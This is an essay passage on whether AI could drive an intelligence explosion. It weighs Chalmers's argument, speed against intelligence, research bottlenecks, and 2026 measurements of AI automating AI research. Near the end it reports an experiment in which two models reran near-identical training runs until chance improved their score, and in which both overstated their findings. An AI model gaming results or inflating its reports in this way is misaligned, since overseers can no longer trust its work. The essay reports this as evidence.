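The philosopher David Chalmers treated the subject more formally in 2010. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His three premises are that there will be AI before long, that AI will soon lead to AI+, and that AI+ will soon lead to AI++. Each carries the condition "absent defeaters", meaning that no disaster, lack of interest or deliberate prevention gets in the way. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon" within decades.

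Chalmers stipulates that an increase in speed with no other relevant change does not count as an increase in intelligence. It follows that an intelligence explosion and a speed explosion are logically independent. Machines could design ever more intelligent successors at an unchanging pace, or ever faster successors that were no more intelligent, as in Yudkowsky's loop of 1996. The stipulation doesn't prove that Vinge was right about the dog, but it does mean that anyone who claims faster minds will lead to better ones has to supply an argument.

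Chalmers applies the distinction to brain emulation. He argues that the step from AI to AI+ depends on an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Machine learning probably qualifies, since researchers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Emulation differs because once a copy reproduces the brain's behaviour, making it more accurate does not make it more intelligent, and faster hardware only makes the same mind faster. Emulation could still help a great deal, since emulated researchers running fast or in large clusters might find an extendible method much sooner than biological ones, and people might learn from the emulation how to modify it.

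Chalmers therefore needs speed mainly to justify the word "soon". His argument for the step from AI+ to AI++ is a more precise version of Good's, and like Good's it supports a sequence of machines but not a timetable for them. To conclude that the sequence will be quick, he adds the premise that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than the human brain. Someone who rejected that premise could accept the rest of his argument and still think that the explosion would take a thousand years.

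### The proportionality thesis

The sequence itself depends on the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If people can build a machine 10 percent more intelligent than themselves, that machine can build one 10 percent more intelligent again, and so on. Chalmers calls this the most crucial assumption in the argument and gives three ways it might fail:

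- There may be an upper limit to intelligence.
- Returns may diminish, the possibility that Good did not address. If the first gain is 10 percent and each later one is half the one before, the total never exceeds about 21 percent.
- Intelligence may not go with design ability, in which case a more intelligent system need not be a better designer.

Chalmers thinks diminishing returns may be the most serious of the structural problems, but he still finds the thesis plausible because small differences between designers seem to produce large differences in what they design. He suggests that Turing differed only modestly from an average person, yet Turing designed a computer and an average person would design nothing important. This example is weak support, because Turing built on other people's mathematics and engineering, and the computer was not a more intelligent designer than he was. The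 thesis requires designers who improve on *themselves* by a steady percentage, and there is no human example of that.

The percentages also depend on the scale. Chalmers notes that if the argument works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of it. On a logarithmic measure, for example, equal percentage gains become equal steps, each a smaller proportion of the total than the last. He therefore restricts the argument to measures that fit our intuitions about what counts as far more intelligent. That is reasonable, but intuition is little help in judging whether one mind is 10 percent more intelligent than another, let alone a hundred times.

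Two years later the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 commentaries on the paper. In his reply, Chalmers called it "a mild disappointment" that none had focused on the proportionality thesis, since the success of his arguments might depend largely on it. The AI researcher Drew McDermott came closest, objecting that a series of ever smaller increases reaches a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions require every generation to improve by at least a fixed amount, which rules out such a series. His answer is logically correct but, as he acknowledged, leaves open whether machines could keep meeting that requirement.

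The same reply contains a good test of the thesis, prompted by a teacher who heard Chalmers speak at Berkeley. Teachers teach other teachers, so a superteacher, better than any existing one, could produce even better teachers, and there would be a "teaching explosion". Hardly anyone expects this. Chalmers suggests that a teacher who is 10 percent better may not produce pupils who are 10 percent better, and that the pupils' brains set limits anyway. A defender of Good can say that designers of machines don't have to work with a fixed brain. But the two arguments have the same form, so the reason to expect an explosion in one case and not the other has to come from facts about machine design.

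### Forty-nine generations

Chalmers also describes the speed and intelligence explosions working together. In his example, each generation of machines takes two subjective years to produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent, and this can continue indefinitely. Each generation takes half as long as the last, as in Yudkowsky's 1996 series, so after four calendar years there have been infinitely many generations, and both speed and intelligence have passed every finite level. Chalmers accepts that physics rules out infinite growth, but thinks that both might still go far beyond the human range.

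It is easier to see what each part contributes with a finite target. A hundredfold gain in intelligence, at 10 percent per generation, requires 49 generations, because 1.1 multiplied by itself 48 times is about 97 and once more makes it about 107. Those generations take 98 subjective years in total. How long they take by the calendar depends on how fast the machines run:

| Speed | Gain per generation | Calendar years for 49 generations | Final intelligence (start = 1) |
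|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 10% | 98 | 107 |
| Doubles until 8 times | 10% | 15 | 107 |
| Doubles until 1,024 times | 10% | 4.1 | 107 |
| Doubles without limit | 10% | just under 4 | 107 |
| Doubles without limit | 10%, then half the previous gain | just under 4 | 1.21 |
| Doubles without limit | none | just under 4 | 1 |

If speed stops increasing at 1,024 times, the first ten generations take almost four years and the other 39 take about four weeks in total. Unlimited doubling would save only those four weeks, and it would require the last generation to design and build its successor in less than a quarter of a microsecond. Infinite speed therefore adds almost nothing to the case for a rapid explosion beyond what a thousandfold speedup provides. Even an eightfold speedup would shorten a century to fifteen years.

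The last three rows have the same timetable but very different results. In this model, speed determines when the machines reach a given level of intelligence, but which levels they can reach depends on the proportionality thesis. Speed affects the level only if something cuts the process short. If a war ended all research after ten years, machines at constant speed would have completed five generations and be about 1.6 times as intelligent as at the start, while those whose speed doubled would have become more than a hundred times as intelligent long before then.

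Speed also matters if the thesis fails. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that a limited increase in intelligence, combined with a large increase in speed, would produce at least some of the effects of an explosion. In his reply to McDermott, he argued that even if human brains are close to the best possible algorithms, speed and numbers alone might produce something very close to AI++. He imagined a being that does in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years, and said it would be to us as we are to dogs, if not mice.

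Five years in a second is a speed-up of about 160 million, with hundreds of minds working at once. Such a being would certainly be enormously powerful. But Vinge used the comparison with dogs to show that speed is *not* enough, and his use of it is better on that point. Humans completed the Manhattan Project in five years, whereas dogs would never have completed it, however long they had. Chalmers has described a vast difference in how much two minds can do in a given time, which may be all that matters to someone who has to compete with the faster one.

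### The view from inside and outside

Marcus Hutter, another AI researcher who commented in 2012, asked what an explosion would look like to the minds taking part in it and to ordinary humans watching. If a whole simulated society speeds up uniformly, its members cannot notice, because their clocks speed up along with their thoughts. In the combined case above, they would see intelligence rise by 10 percent every two years, which is exponential growth. It reaches infinity after four years only when measured in outside time.

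Outsiders would have trouble following the explosion. With unlimited doubling, they would see ten generations in a little under four years and all the rest in the 34 hours after that. Hutter doubted that outsiders could observe the whole process. Chalmers thought Hutter was probably right but expected outsiders to notice something. Even an "inward" explosion, in which the machines get faster without spreading, would probably affect the world around it, and an "outward" one might allow outsiders to interact with it briefly or might bring "sudden death".

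Hutter also found it hard to draw a line between gains in speed and gains in intelligence. Chalmers agreed, and offered his instant Manhattan Project as an example. He suggested separating improvements in speed from improvements in algorithms, which is easier, and then stipulating which of them count as intelligence. He thought the participants should also be able to notice better algorithms from inside, because these would change how they think as well as how fast. He doubted that everything would speed up together, so the participants would have slower processes against which to notice their own speed, as Yudkowsky's uploads had the planets.

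## Whether faster researchers would make progress faster

Solomonoff, Yudkowsky and Chalmers each arrive at a date by assuming that progress speeds up in proportion to the thinking that goes into it. In Solomonoff's equation, for example, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate at which computing gets cheaper. Computer chips offer the best test of this assumption, because engineers have sustained Moore's law for half a century and economists have counted how many people it took.

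### Eighteen times as many researchers

Bloom, Jones and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that keeping chip density doubling on schedule takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They count researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, so the count reflects spending on equipment as well as people. The doubling time stayed near two years, much as Hanson had argued in 1998, whereas under Solomonoff's equation this increase in researchers would have cut it to about six weeks.

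The equation needs a term for rising difficulty, and the simplest is

*d(ln x)/dt = Acx^(−β)*

As before, *x* is the computing power a dollar buys, *c* is the size of the research community and *A* is a constant. The new exponent β sets how much harder each improvement is than the last, and setting β = 0 reduces the equation to Solomonoff's original. Bloom and colleagues estimate that β is about 0.2 for chips, so each doubling raises the number of researchers needed for the next one by 15 percent. Density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, and a 15 percent increase compounded 21 times gives the factor of 18.

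Solomonoff's other equation, *dc/dt = Rx*, stays as it was. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating gives

*x^(1+β) = 1 + (1+β)A(c² − 1)/(2R)*

Once *c* is large, *x* and *dc/dt* both grow in proportion to *c*^(2/(1+β)). If β is below 1, that exponent is above 1 and the community reaches infinite size in a finite time. If β is 1, the community grows exponentially, and if β is above 1, it grows more slowly than that. With Solomonoff's middle budget, *R* = 0.1, the infinity point moves from 11 years to 14.6 if β is 0.2, to about 26 if β is 0.5, and to 71 if β is 0.8.

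Yudkowsky's loop has the same threshold. If a fixed team of researchers thinks at speed *x*, then *dx/dt = Ax^(2−β)*, and *x* becomes infinite after 1/(*A*(1 − β)) years. When the first doubling takes two subjective years, this happens after 2.9 years for β = 0 and 3.6 for β = 0.2. An eighteenfold rise in the effort needed for progress delays the outcome predicted by both arguments by only a quarter to a third.

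The amended model is an illustration, since an exponent fitted to four decades of chips may not hold for the next twenty doublings. The exponent may also be too low. As Kitchen pointed out in 1996, chip designers used ever better computers, so the factor of 18 understates how many more people the work would have needed with the tools of 1971.

Soft Machines' *Eroom's law strikes again* makes a different objection, that transistor counts are the wrong measure because users care about computing power. Solomonoff's *x* is computing power per dollar, so the objection applies here, but the estimates on that measure are similar. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), cite Davidson's earlier estimate that each doubling of cumulative research spending halved the cost of computing about seven times, or about five times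 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022. In the amended equation, *x* eventually grows as cumulative research to the power 1/β, so those figures correspond to β values of about 0.14 and 0.2. Eth and Davidson warn that the figures may somewhat overstate the returns.

Another possible explanation for the history of chips is that the problems did not get much harder, and the extra engineers mostly duplicated one another's work or waited for one another. That would weaken Solomonoff's argument, in which the explosion comes from the number of researchers. It would barely affect Yudkowsky's, because doubling an engineer's speed does not add to the duplication or waiting. Bloom and colleagues' data cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

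### Chess ratings

The computer scientist Edward Felten gave a more pessimistic example in 2018, on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Over more than thirty years, the hardware and algorithms behind chess programs improved exponentially, but the programs' Elo ratings rose in a nearly straight line. A player rated 100 points above another should win 64 percent of the time. Felten suggests that designing machines may follow the same pattern. If intelligence grows at a rate proportional only to its own logarithm, then at time *T* it has grown roughly as *T* log *T*, which is barely faster than a straight line, so there is no explosion.

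The result of the chess example depends on the scale, which was also a problem with Chalmers's percentages. Elo is logarithmic, with every extra 100 points multiplying the odds of winning by about 1.8, so a straight line in rating is exponential growth in the odds. Judging whether chess programs would have exploded requires a unit of improvement that feeds back into the research, such as the computing needed to reach a given standard of play. Forethought reports such an estimate by the research group Epoch AI, in which each doubling of cumulative research on chess programs doubled their efficiency about 0.8 times, equivalent to a β of 1.25. Felten's conclusion therefore holds for chess even on this fairer measure, though narrowly, while chips are well past the threshold for an explosion.

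### Work that keeps its old pace

Both equations assume that all of research speeds up with the researchers, but much of it may not. A chip factory takes time to build, a training run occupies a data centre for months, and an experiment on a physical material takes as long as the physical process being studied.

Suppose a fraction *f* of research time stays at its old pace while the rest goes *s* times faster. Work that took one year now takes *f* + (1 − *f*)/*s* years, so the total speed-up is

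*S = 1/(f + (1 − f)/s)*

However large *s* becomes, *S* can't exceed 1/*f*. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program gains from extra processors. If 10 percent of the work keeps its old pace, the limit is ten:

| Speed of thought | Total speed-up | Share of time spent on the slow work |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.3 | 53% |
| 100 times | 9.2 | 92% |
| 1,000 times | 9.9 | 99% |
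| 1,000,000 times | just under 10 | almost all |

A researcher sped up a million-fold gains almost nothing over one sped up a thousandfold. Both spend nearly all their calendar time waiting.

Delays that faster thinking can't shorten weaken the speed explosion much more than diminishing returns do. In Yudkowsky's series the first generation takes two years. If 10 percent of that, or 73 days, never shrinks, each later generation takes 73 days plus thinking time that shrinks toward zero. The series no longer adds up to a finite total, so the model no longer predicts infinite computing power in a finite time. Computing power instead grows exponentially, doubling about five times a year. Chalmers's 49 generations would take 13.4 years instead of just under four, which is still far less than the 98 years they would take at human speed.

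The weak point in this reasoning is that it holds *f* constant. Fast thinkers who spend most of their time waiting have a strong reason to find ways to wait less, and Forethought lists several. They could use small experiments to predict the results of large ones, as OpenAI did for some of GPT-4's properties, using runs with less than a thousandth of the computing. They could catch errors before starting a run and stop it as soon as the result was clear. They could also use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next training run. With a thirtyfold gain, for example, they could cut a two-month run to a third of its length and still give the system ten times as much effective computing.

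Even small reductions in the slow part would make the total finite again, if they continued. If the slow part began at 73 days and shrank by 10 percent in each generation, all the waiting would add up to two years, and the series would reach infinity after 5.6 years instead of four. Whether the reductions can continue probably depends on the field. Software engineers can redesign a training run to shorten it, but a chip maker can do little to speed up pouring a factory's foundations.

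The 1/*f* limit is also the strictest case, because it assumes that no slow task can be skipped or replaced. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones (2025) treats the strength of such bottlenecks as varying between fields, along with the share of tasks AI performs and its productivity at them.

### Returns to research on AI software

Eth and Davidson leave out the factory by asking what would happen if hardware stopped improving once AI systems could do all of AI research. Better software would let the same machines run more AI researchers, who would improve the software further. They use *r* for the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles, so *r* is 1/β in the amended equation. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and gradually slows if it is below 1.

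Their toy model shows why. One artificial researcher writes a paper a month, and the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, so it takes two months. There are then two researchers, and if the next doubling needs three papers, they finish in a month and a half. If each later doubling needs 50% more papers than the one before, the number of researchers reaches infinity after eight months. But if the second doubling needs six papers and the third eighteen, the first three doublings take two months, three months, and four and a half months.

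For image recognition, the field they consider most relevant among those with a careful estimate, the central estimate of *r* is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Including improvements in what systems can do, as well as how efficiently they do it, brings their best guess to between 1 and 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers had more computing every year while past software progress took place, and in this scenario they would not. The final range includes values above and below the threshold, so it doesn't settle whether an explosion would occur.

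Whether *r* is above the threshold may matter less than it seems. If *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows throughout, but software still improves about thirtyfold in ten months.

None of this is evidence about speed in particular. The researchers in the toy model never get faster, and every gain in efficiency goes into running more of them. Forethought assumes the same when it says that the computing used to train a leading system could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words per second. That is about four times as fast as people speak, which is roughly two and a half words per second, and the copies can work all night, but their words may be worth less. Eth and Davidson allow that the first systems able to automate research might need thousands of seconds of thought to match one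 second of an expert's, in which case they would be slower than people at research.

### A company of slow people

Nobody has employed a researcher who thinks fifty times faster, but one can ask how badly a company would do if its staff thought fifty times slower. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (Greenblatt and Lifland, 2025) does this by comparing three imaginary companies. NormalCorp resembles a future AI laboratory, with 4,000 staff and a year to work. SlowCorp has the same total amount of computing, but only a week, 800 staff and nobody better than today's median researcher. AutomatedCorp has fifty years, 200,000 staff and only world-class researchers.

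Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that SlowCorp would progress at least ten times more slowly than NormalCorp. If so, he argues, AutomatedCorp should progress at least ten times faster than NormalCorp, and his best guess is about twenty times. Anyone who thinks faster staff would hardly help because computing is the constraint should also think that SlowCorp would progress almost as fast as NormalCorp.

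But the formula for slow work lets one accept that slower researchers would greatly delay progress without accepting that faster ones would speed it up as much. Suppose 10 percent of NormalCorp's research time goes on work whose pace does not depend on its staff. If the staff think fifty times slower, research that took a year takes 0.1 + 0.9 × 50 years, or about 45, which is close to the full fifty-fold slowdown. If they think fifty times faster, research speeds up only 8.5 times, because the work that does not depend on them takes up most of the remaining time.

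Greenblatt and Lifland consider a version of this objection that compares research to growing wheat, which needs both land and water. A hundredth of the water would ruin the crop, while a hundred times as much would hardly improve it. They reply that AI research has coped with a change of more than seven orders of magnitude in computing since 2012, so the present balance between computing and staff is not special. They also imagine aliens who think fifty times slower than people. These aliens could make the same objection and would be wrong, because people have shown that research can go much faster.

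The alien example is a good answer to anyone who rules out a large speed-up on general grounds, but a weaker one to someone who has measured how much of their time researchers spend waiting, because the aliens would have measured a much smaller share. If a bottleneck takes a fixed amount of time, research can become twenty times faster only if that bottleneck takes up no more than 5 percent of research time today. AutomatedCorp might avoid this limit by choosing better experiments, but then part of the gain would come from the quality of its staff rather than their speed.

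The thought experiment changes the speed, number and quality of researchers together, and the effect of each is a guess. It explicitly counts fifty times the staff as only about three times the useful labour, because large groups are hard to coordinate. It does not discount the fifty-fold gain in speed, but a factor of three in that gain comes from working around the clock. A company of ordinary people could match that factor by hiring two more shifts, if nothing were lost in handing over the work.

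### What the laboratories measured in 2026

By 2026 AI systems were doing a large share of AI research, so researchers could check some of these guesses against evidence. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, includes an index of how much of the company's research and development its model Claude performs. The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude studied how people and AI carried them out, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. In August Claude led about 26 percent of the work, up from under 1 percent in February. Leading meant doing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude did none of the measured work with full autonomy.

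Lines of code would be a poor substitute for such an index. If engineers spent half their time writing code and AI made that half 50 times faster, their work overall would go slightly less than twice as fast. The extra lines may also come from longer code for the same task, or from code nobody would have bothered to write by hand.

Neither measure distinguishes faster agents from more agents, though OpenAI's figures suggest more agents. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI's research organisation logs 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour, and that a growing number of its researchers run four or more agents at once. It also warns that tasks which are hard to automate could constrain progress as they take up more of researchers' time, as we would expect from the last column of the table above.

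One could look at the results of research instead of the effort. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities models need for AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. But METR (2026) cautions elsewhere that to work out how much of such progress is due to AI's own research, one must also estimate how much human researchers and computing contributed. The trend also lags behind the research, because nobody can observe a capability until a model has it.

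*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI tested invention more directly. Epoch gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time each and asked them to devise a new way to improve a language model after its main training. It compared their results with a method that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but its technique made training much slower, and at equal training time it achieved 15 percent. Fable's technique brought no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score. Two newer models, whose training had probably included the human paper, still did not fully solve the task.

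This is the clearest evidence against relying on speed alone, although it comes from a single task and both models already have successors. A model that reruns the same experiment to try to get a lucky result would mostly use up its processor time sooner if it were a thousand times faster. More attempts might eventually include a good idea, but someone would have to recognise it, and both models' reports overstated their findings. The newer models' failures suggest that carrying out an idea is also a bottleneck.

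The speed and number of AI agents would combine in work that needs no factory or training run, such as proving a theorem. For example, if 10,000 agents found a proof in 88 hours, they would have done 880,000 agent-hours of work, or about 100 agent-years.

One agent at the same speed would need a century to do as much work, and one agent 10,000 times faster could do it in 88 hours. Such a proof would show what 100 agent-years can achieve, but it would take only four days mostly because so many agents would work in parallel. At ten words per second, a single agent writes about 3.2 million words in 88 hours, and a chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the one before could be no longer than that. A person talking at normal speed for forty hours a week would take about nine weeks to say that many words. By this rough estimate, speed and longer hours would let each agent do about 17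 times as much as a person in the same time, while working in parallel would multiply the effort by 10,000.
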